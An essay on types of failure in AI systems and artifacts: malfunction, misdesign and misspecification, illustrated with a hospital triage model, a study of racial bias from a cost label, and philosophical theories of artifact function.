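# Malfunction, misdesign and misspecification in AI system failures

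## Three ways an AI system can go wrong

Malfunction, misdesign and misspecification are three kinds of failure in artifacts, the things people make or adapt for a purpose. A malfunction occurs when a particular system, used properly and under the intended conditions, fails to do what its design enables it to do. Misdesign is a fault in the design, which either cannot meet an adequate requirement or meets it with harmful side effects that a better design would avoid. Misspecification is a fault in the requirement, which fails to capture what the people who set it wanted, so a system can satisfy it completely and still do harm.

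Writing about AI often fails to distinguish malfunction, misdesign and misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, lists both unreliable performance and loss of human control as risks from "malfunctions". Used this broadly, the word covers both a faulty server and a system that works flawlessly towards a goal nobody wanted. The broad use is harmless for many purposes, but it is unhelpful when somebody has to fix the system.

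### From what people want to what the machine does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes the philosopher Giuseppe Primiero's six levels of a computer system: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and execution. Its example is a phone app that blocks nuisance calls. The intention is the customer's wish to stop hearing from call centres. The specification turns this wish into requirements: the app must keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every set number of days, check each incoming call against it, and block calls from listed numbers. The algorithm is a procedure that meets these requirements. Programmers write it as source code, a compiler translates that into machine code, and a processor executes the machine code.

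Each level sets the standard for the one below. The code is right if it carries out the algorithm, the algorithm is right if it meets the specification, and the specification is right if it matches the intention. A call centre that changes its number every morning will get past an app that follows the specification exactly, and the customer will have good reason to complain because the specification doesn't match the intention.

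When a system and its specification disagree, people normally change the system. The philosopher Raymond Turner treats this as the defining feature of a specification, which he says has "correctness jurisdiction" over the artifact. He admits that this is an idealisation. People sometimes revise the specification instead, because what they asked for turns out to be physically impossible or too expensive, or they realise they asked for the wrong thing.

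AI models differ in the middle of this chain, where a process called training produces the model's rules and nobody writes them by hand. A current AI model is a large network of simple calculations, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections in it. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far the outputs fall short, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall.

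The training objective is the measure that training improves by adjusting the model's weights. For a model that predicts something, it is usually the gap between the model's predictions and the answers recorded in the examples, called labels. If the developers wanted something but did not express it in the objective or the examples, it has no influence on the weights.

Reward has the same role in reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use after first training a model on large amounts of data. The model produces an output, a person or an automatic check scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

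The chain for a trained model starts with what people want. They express it in a specification, partly in words and partly as tests, examples and a training objective. Engineers choose a design and a training process, the training produces a model, and an organisation installs a running copy, usually inside a larger system with filters, tools and a user interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system that combines several models with such components. People then use the system, and use can go wrong too. A hospital that runs a model built for adults on its children's ward may get terrible results even if the design is good and the copy is sound.

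### The same patient, misranked three times

Suppose an emergency department uses a model to rank waiting patients by urgency. The model scores each patient from their record, and the nurses call the patient with the highest score first. One evening a 58-year-old woman arrives with pneumonia. Her pulse and temperature are only slightly raised, but her blood oxygen is dangerously low at 84 per cent, and she should be second in the queue. The model ranks her nineteenth. She waits four hours and ends up in intensive care.

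In the first version of the story, the hospital runs the model on four servers, and a bad memory chip in one of them has altered some of the stored weights. Her record happened to go to that server. The other three rank her second. This is a malfunction, and replacing the chip and reloading the weights fixes it.

Hardware does fail in roughly this way. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) deals with processors that return wrong results without an error message, usually because of a defect that shows only under certain conditions. The evidence comes from training, not from finished models in use in hospitals, and it is mixed. Most models that the researchers fine-tuned on faulty machines performed about as well as those from a healthy machine, but on some machines the error measure spiked, and in some cases the spike ruined the weights. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao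 (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, likewise found that intermittent faults could cause lasting deviations in a model's weights. Every copy of the model inherits damage done during training, so comparing the installed copies with one another will not reveal it, even though the training machine malfunctioned.

In version two, all four servers rank the woman nineteenth. The developers wanted a model of urgency but had no record of how urgent past cases had been, so they trained it to predict what each patient's treatment had cost, reasoning that sicker people cost more. The woman lives far from the hospital and seldom sees a doctor, and patients with records like hers have cost little to treat, so the model predicts a low cost for her. The model predicts cost very well, but the specification was wrong, and fixing it means training the model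 on a different label.

A real case of this is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick out patients for extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). At the score where the system put patients forward automatically, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted cost, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses. The researchers attributed this gap to barriers to care and to the way the health system treats Black patients. Because of the gap, even an accurate prediction of cost would understate how ill Black patients were.

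To test how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a repair, replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and cost while keeping the data, inputs and training process the same. This reduced the researchers' measure of bias, the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients with the same score, by 84 per cent. The result is strong evidence that the problem lay in the choice of label. Still, Obermeyer and colleagues grant that cost was reasonable to predict, since one aim of the care programmes was to save money. Whether a specification captures "what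 people wanted" therefore depends on which people are meant, and they may have wanted more than one thing.

In version three the developers got the requirement right. Senior nurses reviewed thousands of old cases and marked how soon each patient had needed a doctor, and the developers trained the model on those marks. But the oxygen readings came from the monitors in a separate file, a third of the records had no reading, and an engineer set the loading program to discard the readings. Without the oxygen reading, the woman's record looks like that of somebody with a bad cough. Again all four servers rank her nineteenth. This is misdesign, because no choice of weights could make up for information that never reaches the model. The engineers have to restore the readings and retrain the model.

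The three evenings look the same from the waiting room, but the differences appear when someone tries the wrong repair. Reloading the weights fixes version one if the bad chip has been replaced, but in the other two versions it restores the flaw. Retraining the model in version one might seem to work for a while, because the new weights replace the corrupted ones, until the bad chip corrupts them too. Adding more medical data in version two may only make the model better at predicting cost. Commissioning new labels in version three wastes the nurses' time, because the old labels were fine.

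An investigator can start with a simple test, running the woman's record on another server. A different answer suggests that the fault is in the original server's copy of the model. If the answers match, the investigator can test the model against its own labels. The model from version two of the story will pass, while the model from version three will do badly on patients whose main symptom is low oxygen. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, treat any error in the training data as a design error, which would arguably put the cost label and the missing oxygen readings in the same category, although the story separates them.

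### Types, copies and the broken brake

The comparison between servers relies on a distinction between a type and its copies. The type is the common design, such as a model of car or a released AI model. A copy, which philosophers call a token, is one car or one running installation. We judge a copy by comparing it with others of its type. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, give the example of a cheap dart gun that often misses. If it hits as often as other guns of the same make, nothing is wrong with that particular gun, even if a professional one is more accurate. They caution against comparing a broken gun only with other broken guns.

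A whole type can be bad, and then the copies are no worse than one should expect. Floridi and colleagues mention a gas oven whose makers left out a heat shield, so that it cooked perfectly well and scorched the floor underneath. No single oven had broken, and the fault was in the design they all shared. Types also nest inside wider types. If every camera of one make failed to take pictures, each would be a normal specimen of that make and a hopeless specimen of a camera. The hospital model in version three is in the same position: every copy is a perfectly good copy of that release, and a bad tool for ranking emergency patients. Which comparison matters depends on what one is trying to find out. (Installations, in this usage, include the hardware. Floridi and colleagues would blame the chip in version one and deny that the software had malfunctioned at all.)

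These verdicts all depend on the idea that a thing can have a function it fails to perform. The philosopher Karen Neander, whom Floridi and colleagues quote, holds that a brake is a brake "in virtue of what it is supposed to do", whatever its structure or behaviour. Function in this sense is a standard that applies to broken brakes as much as to working ones. If function only described what a thing does, a brake that no longer stopped the car would not be for stopping cars, and nobody could call it broken.

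The standard concerns what a thing can do, more than what it did on one occasion. A sound anti-aircraft missile sometimes misses, and a missile is defective only if it is unable to hit its target. The standard also excludes improvised uses that were never part of a thing's function, so a telephone that makes a poor doorstop has not malfunctioned. Philosophers disagree about what determines an artifact's function. The views described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* include Ruth Millikan's, which rests mainly on the history of the earlier things an artifact copies, and that of Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, which starts from the plan for its use that designers pass on to users. Both views lead to the same conclusion about the brake, though they may differ on stranger artifacts.

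### Turing's two kinds of mistake

An early form of the question appears in Turing (1950). Alan Turing thought people who said that machines could never make mistakes were confusing two kinds of error. Errors of functioning occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions that cannot have them by definition, and in that sense machines never err. Errors of conclusion are possible only once somebody attaches a meaning to the output. A machine with no faults could still make this kind of error, for example by repeatedly typing "0 = 1".

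The first version of the hospital story is an error of functioning. The other two are errors of conclusion, a category that later readers have interpreted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with programs that meet their specification when the specification does not express what the users required, while Buda and colleagues describe it as failure in a program's design. Turing did not need to choose between these readings, since either kind of error would show that machines can be wrong.

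His own milder example fits neither reading very well. He wrote that a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction must be expected to reach some false ones. Reasoning from limited evidence leads to such errors even when nothing is broken, badly designed or badly specified. Buda and colleagues make the same point about trained models, which learn an approximation from examples and face some variation that no input explains. Even an excellent ranking model will therefore misrank some patients. A single misranked patient is a reason to investigate, but the investigation may find none of the three failures.

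### Where the failure lies, and who answers for it

People can agree on every technical detail of a failure, including where in the chain it occurred, and still disagree about which people or organisations must answer for it. In 2008 a patch for the online game EVE Online used the file name boot.ini, which was also the name of a file Windows needed to start, and several thousand computers would not start afterwards. Floridi and colleagues trace the failure to the design of the patch and hold that only the designer can be responsible for a design error. Critics whom Buda and colleagues discuss put some of the blame on Microsoft's engineers, because their operating system allowed the file to be deleted.

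In version one of the hospital story, the fault is in a memory chip. Responsibility might lie with the chip's manufacturer, the hospital technicians who ignored a warning light, or the developers, if they shipped the model without a check that the stored weights were intact. In version two, the developers seem most clearly responsible, but if their manual stated plainly that the score predicts cost and the hospital bought the model to rank patients by urgency anyway, the hospital's managers have to answer for that decision.

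## The function an artifact gets from its history and use

A broken brake is still for stopping the car, so something other than its present behaviour must give it that function. Ruth Millikan argues that the function comes from the earlier brakes that people copied because they worked. Beth Preston, a philosopher of material culture, accepts much of this account but denies that designers' intentions have special power to settle what a thing is for. The disagreement matters more for new inventions, products that customers put to unexpected uses, and charms that have never worked than it does for brakes.

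### Copying what worked

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) summarizes a definition that fills two chapters of Millikan's 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. A thing can have a proper function in two ways. The simpler way, which gives it a direct proper function, depends on copying. A thing has the direct proper function F if it is a copy (or a copy of a copy) of earlier things that did F partly because of features the copying preserved, and if it exists because they did F.

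A factory makes an ordinary can opener by copying earlier openers, which opened cans partly because they had a hard cutting wheel. People bought those openers because they opened cans, and factories made more because people bought them. The openers may also have glinted in the sun, but glinting is not one of their functions, because the glint never led a factory to make another opener.

Under the last step in the definition, things with the feature must have done better than things without it, so that the feature's effect explains why this line of things survived. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, requires this contrast because she does not want to give a function to every stage in a repeating cycle, since each stage helps, through its effects, to bring about its own return.

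Millikan took "proper" from the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", and does not mean it as praise. She uses "norm" for any measure from which things can depart. The proper function of a thumbscrew is to cause pain, so a thumbscrew that causes none is defective by that standard, whether or not one approves of thumbscrews.

Malfunction is possible on this account because rust can change what an opener does but not where it came from. Millikan argues that resemblance to working openers can't replace history in explaining why the rusty one is still an opener. A piece of driftwood can look just like an oar without being one, and she thinks it absurd to ask which features a useless can opener must share with a working one. Function also can't be defined by what most things of a kind do, since they may hardly ever perform their function. Capraru points out in *Teleological functional explanations* that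 most fire alarms never have to warn anybody of a dangerous fire.

History also helps to distinguish a defective thing from one that is merely in the wrong conditions. A desk lamp lights when someone presses the switch, but not if it is unplugged, under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Millikan suggests that the normal conditions for a thing are roughly those in which its predecessors succeeded, which for lamps means plugged in, dry and at room temperature. A lamp is therefore not defective just because it fails to light when unplugged, but it is defective if its switch is broken. Without this history, normal conditions are hard to define. Defining them as the conditions in which lamps work properly is circular, and defining them as average conditions fails because the average place in the universe is nearly empty and close to absolute zero.

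An awkward consequence of the theory is that a perfect double of a can opener, formed by chance from scattered molecules, would have no proper function even though it could open cans. It would not be a copy of anything, and nothing with a function would have produced it. Millikan, whose own example is the double of a living person, accepts this. She offers a theory of what functions are, much as a chemist might explain what water is, rather than a description of how people use the word "function". She compares the double to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even if they know their language perfectly. She ultimately defends such a definition on the grounds that it is useful, so ordinary artifacts test it better than cosmic accidents do.

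### What a new device gets from its maker

The first can opener was not a copy of earlier can openers, so it cannot have got its function by the first route. Millikan's second route lets a thing get its function from whatever produced it. Roughly, a thing has a derived proper function F if the device that produced it had F as a function in the circumstances and normally gets F done by producing things like this. "Device" here is a very broad term that includes human intentions.

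*Biofunctions* illustrates the idea with an adding machine. The machine's function is always to produce the sum of whatever someone enters, even though the number it shows is different almost every time. Millikan calls this a relational function. When somebody enters 59 and 79, the machine temporarily has the narrower function of showing 138. It has that function even if nobody has entered those two numbers before, because the narrower function is only the general one applied to a particular input.

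On this view, intentions are similar. Their general function, established by evolution, is to bring about whatever the person intends. If a woman intends to make something that opens cans, her intention has the function of getting cans opened, and the device she makes inherits that function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the device is supposed to open cans even if it works in a completely new way or doesn't work. Millikan recalls the train brake that Christopher Robin made with a "string sort of thing" and called a very good brake, though it had not worked yet. He is right that it is a brake, and Millikan says the funny part is his claim that it's a very good one.

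All this rests on a large claim about minds. Millikan acknowledges that she has to assume evolutionary theory is true to show that a screwdriver has a proper function. A reader who finds that too much to assume can keep the first route and drop the second, as Preston does for her own reasons.

### Parts of a working whole

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, asks instead how a system manages to do what it does. An assembly line can produce a finished product because the worker or machine at each point can do a simpler task and the tasks happen in a certain order. Each worker can do many other things, but a worker's function on the line is the task that helps explain what the line can do. If the line makes several products, an ability irrelevant to one may be the worker's function in making another.

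A part *x* of a system *s* has what philosophers call a causal-role function, to do F, relative to an explanation of how *s* can do G, when *x* can do F in *s* and the explanation correctly appeals to that ability. This kind of function requires no history of copying and no designer. Cummins imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building onto an old mosaic. Its shadow happened to mark the hours, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. A visitor who takes the stone for a sundial is right about its function and wrong only about why it is there.

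Critics attack the definition because it requires a thing to be able to perform its function. An opener that cannot open any can does not have the causal-role function of opening cans, so it cannot fail at that function. In a footnote, Cummins accepts that someone thinking of a designer's intention may properly say that a device's function is to prevent accidents even if it cannot prevent any. He sets this use of "function" aside because the things he most wants to explain, such as brains and societies, either have no designers or have none whose intentions would help explain them.

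Millikan's example of a washing machine shows how much a pure causal-role analysis leaves out. The machine cleans clothes, warms the room and rattles the dishes in the cupboard, and one could analyse it as a system for doing any of these. The analyst must then decide which conditions and inputs to allow, and which changes to treat as damage. If the machine stops spinning but its motor still hums, it may still work well as a room heater. The circuit diagram in the manual can't settle the question, because it shows how the makers meant the machine to work, and a pure causal-role analysis must exclude what they meant.

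The critics are right that causal roles alone cannot account for malfunction, but they are still useful when something breaks. A repairer who wants to know why the clothes are still wet has to work out what each part contributes to spinning, which is the kind of analysis Cummins describes. The repairer also has to know that the machine was supposed to spin. Millikan regards both notions of function as legitimate and complains that other writers keep treating her account as a rival to Cummins's.

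### Plates under flowerpots

Preston uses both notions in "Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?" (1998) and a later book, relying on Millikan's account of copying for proper functions and on Cummins for system functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with plates. Their proper function is to hold food, but they also serve as saucers for potted plants, and a stack of them will press the water out of tofu. This pluralism fits the way people judge plates, since they would call a plate defective if it cracked under hot soup but not if it was too light to press tofu.

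A system function can become a proper function. Suppose gardeners buy so many cheap plates to put under flowerpots that a pottery keeps the line in production only because of them. New plates in this line now exist because earlier ones caught water, so catching water has become a proper function of the line. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that even if people used every existing flatiron as a doorstop, we would not classify flatirons as doorstops. Preston's theory can explain why. Nobody made those irons because earlier ones had held doors open, so holding doors is only a system function, however common it is. If a factory began casting new flatirons for the doorstop trade and they sold well, holding doors would become a proper function of the new irons.

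*Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* quotes Parsons and Carlson's version of the copying theory, which suits such cases. On their definition, things of a kind have the proper function F if their recent predecessors met some need or want in the marketplace by doing F, and this led people to manufacture and distribute the ones that exist now. The designer's intentions play no part in this definition. Because only recent predecessors count, a new function can replace an old one that no longer sells the product.

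No version of the theory specifies exactly when the function changes. Suppose the glaze on the plates lets water seep through over several days, too slowly for any diner to notice, and a gardener who finds a ring on the windowsill returns the plate to the shop. If the pottery's trade is all with diners, the plate is sound and the gardener has put it to a use it was never for. If the plates stay in production because gardeners buy them, the complaint is fair. If gardeners buy a tenth of the plates, the theory gives no clear answer. Millikan, discussing biological traits, advises against inventing a rule for how large a contribution an effect must make before it counts as a function, since nature has few clean boundaries and a rule would serve no theoretical purpose. That is sensible advice for a biologist, but it is less help to a shopkeeper who has to decide whether to give a refund.

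Millikan can recognise the new function earlier than Preston can, because her theory includes derived functions. If the potter notices the gardeners and makes a batch for them, the first plate out of the kiln has the derived function of catching water before anyone has bought or copied it.

She might also doubt that the function is entirely new. In *Biofunctions* she insists on describing a function in the most general terms that explain how a thing performs it. Disagreeing with Preston, she says that a dog trained to fetch the newspaper is using its mouth for carrying things, and carrying newspapers is only a special case. By the same reasoning, a plate under a flowerpot keeps something wet off the furniture, much as a plate under a chop does. Pressing tofu is harder to fit under the old description because it depends on the plates' weight.

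### Whether a designer's intention is enough

Many philosophers disagree with Preston and think that people give artifacts their functions simply by intending them. Karen Neander holds that an artifact has a function if its designer believes or hopes that it will have some effect and selects it for that purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on her view a person who uses the heel of a shoe to knock in a nail gives the heel the function of knocking in nails from then on.

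Preston's argument against giving intentions this role runs roughly as follows.

1. To make or use a thing for a purpose, a person needs an intention with a particular content, such as the intention to make a dinner plate or to stand a flowerpot on one.
2. People do not form such intentions in a vacuum. A culture that goes on making plates also passes on the intention to make them, and nobody can intend to use a plate as a plant saucer in a culture without both plates and potted plants.
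3. The making, using and copying that pass on these intentions are the same activities that establish and maintain the functions of plates.
4. A designer's intention is therefore not an independent source of function, and it cannot fix by itself what a thing is for.

The first two steps are convincing for plates in general but less so for the first plate, although its maker presumably knew about bowls or about eating off leaves. The third step also seems right, but the fourth does not follow, because an intention can have a social history and still settle something. A person who makes a will depends on a language, a legal system and a long tradition of inheritance, yet that person's decision settles which nephew gets the house. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Preston also rejects the question of whether purposes or proper functions came first. If neither did,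 then neither intention nor the history of copying has priority over the other.

A better argument for Preston's view is that if intending a use is enough to create a function, it is hard to explain why hammering is not as much the function of a shoe as walking is. Anyone who relies on intentions has to find a difference between the designer's and the user's, and Houkes and Vermaas look for one in the use plans that designers pass on. Preston, whose 2013 book defends what its publisher describes as a non-intentionalist account of function, does not need this difference, because people have repeatedly made shoes for walking and not for hammering. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, is also suspicious of makers' intentions and calls the view that function depends on them "fatally flawed".

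Millikan replied in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1999 and adapted the reply for *Biofunctions*, where she lists Preston's 1998 article among works that overlooked or misunderstood derived functions. She argues that derived functions add nothing to the historical theory. They only look new, because they are "just fragments torn from the same old relational functions operating in new contexts". Millikan can therefore accept the first three steps of Preston's argument. Intentions have histories, and the function of a new device depends on the past through its maker's intention instead of through earlier devices of the same kind.

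The reply also explains why a shoe used to knock in a nail does not gain a derived function from that use. A derived function belongs to what an intention produces, and the intention to knock in the nail produced an act of hammering, not the shoe. That act has its own function and ends when the nail is in. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, goes further than Millikan's reply requires and argues that no theory of function based on selected effects can do without derived functions.

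Suppose a man bakes a cake hoping to win back a friend, and the friend eats it but stays away. On Millikan's theory, winning back the friend appears to be one of the cake's derived functions, because the baker made it for that purpose. Most people would call this the baker's purpose, not a function of the cake. Millikan could answer that a thing usually has a series of functions, some more remote than others, and that it can fail at a remote one without being defective, as this cake did. Still, the example suggests that, on her theory, a maker's intention gives a thing more functions than anyone would want to judge it by.

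### Mirrors that deflect nothing

People make, sell and hang feng shui mirrors to deflect an energy called qi, but no such mirror has ever deflected any. Preston calls this a phantom function. *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* (2019) presents it as an objection she raised to the copying theory, which her 1998 essay had stated more clearly than any other. On that theory, a proper function is an effect that explains why people reproduced earlier things of the kind. Deflecting qi cannot be the mirrors' proper function, because they never had that effect. It cannot be their system function either, because the mirrors would have to be able to do it.

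The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that denying that the mirrors have the function is much less plausible than denying a function to a failed prototype, because talismans, amulets and ineffective medicines are so common. An archaeologist who reported that a fertility charm had no function would miss what mattered most about it.

A defender of the copying theory can look for an effect that the mirrors really have. Perhaps they reassure people, who buy more of them for that reason. Reassurance would then be the proper function, and the false belief that the mirrors deflect qi would help them perform it. Some charms may well survive this way. But the account has the odd result that a mirror does everything it is supposed to do as long as its owner remains deceived.

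Preston later proposed a different criterion, which allows phantom functions to be proper functions after all. *The Problem of Phantom Functions* argues that this criterion cannot account for the purposes and standards essential to proper functions, and that it conflicts with what she says about how copies of new prototypes get their proper functions. The paper prefers an understanding of phantom functions that she had suggested earlier. Standards are a problem here because the copying theory measures a rusty opener against the success of its predecessors, and a mirror has no successful predecessors.

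Millikan's second route seems to do better. The makers intend to produce something that deflects qi, which gives each mirror the derived function of deflecting it. Her rough definition says that the producing device "normally" gets the job done, and no intention to deflect qi has ever succeeded. But intentions in general often bring about what people intend, and on her view the general function is what counts.

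Even if the mirrors have the function of deflecting qi, none of them can malfunction with respect to that function in the narrow sense of failing to do what the design allows. The fault lies with the whole type, because no mirror of this kind can deflect qi, whether it is cracked or intact.

### Davies's objection

Paul Sheldon Davies argued in a 2000 article and a 2001 book that historical theories cannot explain malfunction any better than Cummins's theory can. Capraru describes Davies as accepting only causal-role functions. Davies's examples are biological, but his argument also applies to artifacts such as can openers.

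Suppose that the first can openers on the market had either hard or soft cutting wheels, and only the hard ones got through the lid. Buyers chose those, and factories copied them. This history explains why openers with hard wheels spread, so the kind with a record of success is the hard-wheeled opener. Now suppose a modern factory fails to harden one wheel. The resulting opener lacks the feature that defines the successful kind, so it does not belong to that kind and cannot be defective by its standard. Widening the kind to include all openers would also give the function to the early soft-wheeled make that never opened a can, and nothing in its history justifies that.

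The objection is weak for damage that happens later. An opener that left the factory with a hard wheel and then rusted in a drawer did have the successful feature. Davies holds that it stops belonging to the kind when it loses the feature. A historical theorist can disagree, because the kind's history requires only that the opener came from successful ones, and perhaps that it started out like them.

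The wheel that was soft from the start is the harder case. The historical theorist can say that a thing belongs to a kind because of how it came about, even if it lacks some of the features that made its predecessors successful. The opener with the unhardened wheel is a bad copy of a successful design, made from the same drawings and on the same production line as thousands of working openers. An opener of the old soft-wheeled make may be physically alike, but it is a good copy of an unsuccessful design and has no working predecessors. The theory needs only this difference in history. Millikan says that her definition contains a clause to let certain malformed things have functions they cannot perform.

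A copy can stray only so far before it stops being a copy. If the press jams and produces a lump of steel, the lump came off the line too, but nobody would call it a faulty can opener. The limit is vague, and Millikan is content to leave it that way. Davies could still ask why descent from something successful should place a thing under any standard at all. The theory supports only a modest answer, that there is a measure from which things can depart. The measure matters to a cook with an unopened can because openers that meet it open cans.

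### The first of its kind

A toolmaker builds a gadget meant to loosen jar lids by warming them. Nobody has made anything like it before. She clamps it to a jar and presses the button, but the lid stays cold. Either the design is sound and a soldered joint has broken, or the battery she chose could never have produced enough heat to loosen a lid.

On Cummins's account, it makes no difference which is true. The gadget cannot loosen lids as it stands, so loosening lids is not its function, and it has not malfunctioned. The clamp may have the function of gripping, since it does grip.

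On Preston's theory, the gadget never had the function either. It has no predecessors that people copied for loosening lids, so it lacks the proper function, and it contributes nothing to getting the jar open, so it lacks the system function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that leaves out intentions must either accept that unsuccessful prototypes have no functions or bring intentions in just for those cases. If the toolmaker mends the joint and the gadget works, it acquires a system function. If a factory then copies it because it works, the copies have a proper function and can malfunction. Strangely, the same loose joint would then be a malfunction in the hundredth gadget but not in the first.

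For Millikan, the gadget had its function from the moment it was finished, because the toolmaker's intention gave it one. It malfunctions under either explanation, in the broad sense that it cannot perform its proper function. Neander would also say that the gadget has the function, but would require only that the toolmaker hoped it would perform it. Davies, who wants to do without the notion of malfunction in nature, says that an organ's history sets no standard for the organ to miss, and he would presumably say the same of the gadget's history.

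Millikan's verdict fits best with what the toolmaker does next. She opens the casing to look for what is wrong, which would make little sense if the gadget had no function yet. But her intention gives the gadget the same function whether the joint is loose or the battery is inadequate, and these problems need different repairs. A loose joint keeps the gadget from doing something its design allows, which is a malfunction in the narrow sense. If the battery is inadequate, every part may be working perfectly, and she will have to change the design. To tell these cases apart, one has to know both what she intended and whether she had good reason to expect a gadget of this design to loosen a lid when used as she meant.

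## The function an artifact gets from plans for its use

The example of the toolmaker and the cold jar lid left open what she meant people to do with the gadget and whether she had good reason to expect it to work when they did. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two Dutch philosophers of technology, base their theory of function on both questions. They hold that a designer's first job is to devise a plan by which people can reach a goal. The designer needs to describe a new object only when the plan calls for something that does not exist yet.

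### Drying hair according to plan

A use plan is a series of actions for reaching a goal, including at least one that involves handling the artifact. Vermaas and Houkes (2003) describe one for a blow-dryer in *Developing Plans of Use*. The user fetches the dryer, plugs it in, switches it on, and rubs the hair while moving the dryer so that warm air flows over it. Then the user switches it off, unplugs it and puts it back.

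The goal of a use plan determines how much of the order of its steps matters. A hair dryer has to stay plugged in until the hair is dry, but then it makes no difference whether the user switches it off or unplugs it first. Houkes (2008) makes the same point about cars in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*. A driver has to release the handbrake at the right moment, while somebody who only wants to listen to the radio in the garage can leave the handbrake on.

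A designer starts from the user's goal, such as dry hair, since users seldom ask for a device with the capacity to heat and move air. The designer settles on the nearest feasible version of that goal, works out actions that would achieve it, and describes any new object those actions require. The designer then has to communicate this plan to users. Manuals, advertisements, training courses and pictures on the box can all do this, and so can the object's shape, since most people have learned that buttons are for pushing. Telling users the function is seldom enough. Vermaas and Houkes point out that a crew taking over a new nuclear power station needs to be told more than that it produces electricity.

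This is a reconstruction of what a rational designer would believe and do, and real design is messier. Houkes discusses an adhesive that Spencer Silver hoped would be strong but that turned out very weak. Another designer later found it ideal for removable notes. For Houkes and Vermaas, an artifact has a function only relative to a plan, so the same substance could fail under the first plan and succeed under the second. Aspirin has two plans at once, an occasional high dose for pain and a daily low dose against blood clots.

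### When a person may ascribe a function

Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, call their account the ICE theory because it combines parts of the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories. It is a theory of when somebody is justified in ascribing a function, and the functions it covers are physical or chemical capacities. In the short version that Houkes and Vermaas (2009) give in *Produced to Use*, a person justifiably ascribes a capacity to an artifact as its function, relative to a use plan, if and only if the person meets three conditions:

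- **I:** the person believes that the artifact has the capacity, and that the plan leads to its goal partly because of that capacity.
- **C:** the person can justify these beliefs, for example with test results, a scientific explanation or the word of somebody reliable.
- **E:** the person either communicated the plan and these beliefs to others, or received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds the beliefs.

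The engineer who designed the dryer believes that it can blow warm air and that the plan dries hair partly for that reason. She can defend both beliefs with what she knows about heating wires and fans, and with tests on a prototype. She passes the plan on in a booklet. A customer who reads and trusts the booklet also meets the conditions, without knowing how a heating wire works. Knowledge of proper functions rests mainly on testimony of this kind, as Houkes argues in *Knowledge of artefact functions* (2006). Both the engineer and the customer may therefore say that the dryer's function is to blow warm air, which serves the plan's goal of drying hair.

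The intentional part of the theory consists of the beliefs. The causal-role part requires grounds for thinking that the capacity contributes to the plan's success, much as a worker's task contributes to what Cummins's assembly line can do. The evolutionist part is a history of people passing on the plan, though the plan need not have worked before.

Some cases fail one condition. A doctor who prescribes a placebo does not believe the pill has the capacity to cure anything. Someone who nails up a horseshoe for luck believes it can work but usually cannot justify that belief. A light switch can ignite leaking gas, and an engineer can explain how, but nobody has communicated a plan for using switches to cause explosions.

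The conclusion about the horseshoe presumably applies to feng shui mirrors too. An archaeologist who thinks that nothing deflects qi cannot justifiably say that the mirrors are for deflecting it, but can still report that the people who hung them ascribed that function to them. This seems a good description of what archaeologists do. The theory doesn't settle whether a villager is justified in ascribing the function if everyone she has reason to trust tells her that the mirrors work, because it relies on ordinary standards of justification, and people disagree about how far testimony can justify a belief.

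### Four demands

Houkes and Vermaas say they treat intuitions about artifacts as an engineer would, by listing some familiar facts and turning them into specifications. *Technical Functions* sets four demands that any theory of artifacts must meet.

The theory should allow an artifact a few lasting proper functions as well as passing accidental ones. A car can be used to ram a shopfront, but that is not what it is for, and many warranties exclude damage from improper use. The theory should also allow an artifact to malfunction. It should require some physical support for ascribing a function, even if the item is broken or the use is only temporary. It should also give innovations the intuitively correct functions. Houkes and Vermaas admit that their choice of demands is somewhat arbitrary, and they invite critics to propose other demands and build a theory that meets them.

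A theory on which designers' intentions determine an artifact's functions produces too many of them. Vermaas and Houkes imagine an engineer who designs a laser-guided saw partly to prove her skill and to win her company a share of the market. Neither aim is a function of the saw on their account, because neither is a physical capacity that helps users reach the goal of their plan. For the same reason, winning back a friend is not a function of the cake that a man baked for that purpose. A purely causal theory also produces too many functions, because it counts spreading sawdust as a function of saws. It also fails the demand about malfunction, as Cummins's critics pointed out.

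Theories that rest on reproduction alone fail the demand about innovation, because they assign no function to the first artifact of its kind. Millikan's account of derived functions would assign one to the toolmaker's gadget, but it seems to do so whether or not the toolmaker had grounds for thinking the gadget would work. If so, it fails the demand for physical support.

### Beer for slugs

Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replied that Houkes and Vermaas's own kind of theory does not meet the demand to separate proper from accidental functions. Since neither kind of theory then meets all the demands on the list, she suspected that the demands are inconsistent. She would drop the one about innovation to preserve the social side of artifact function.

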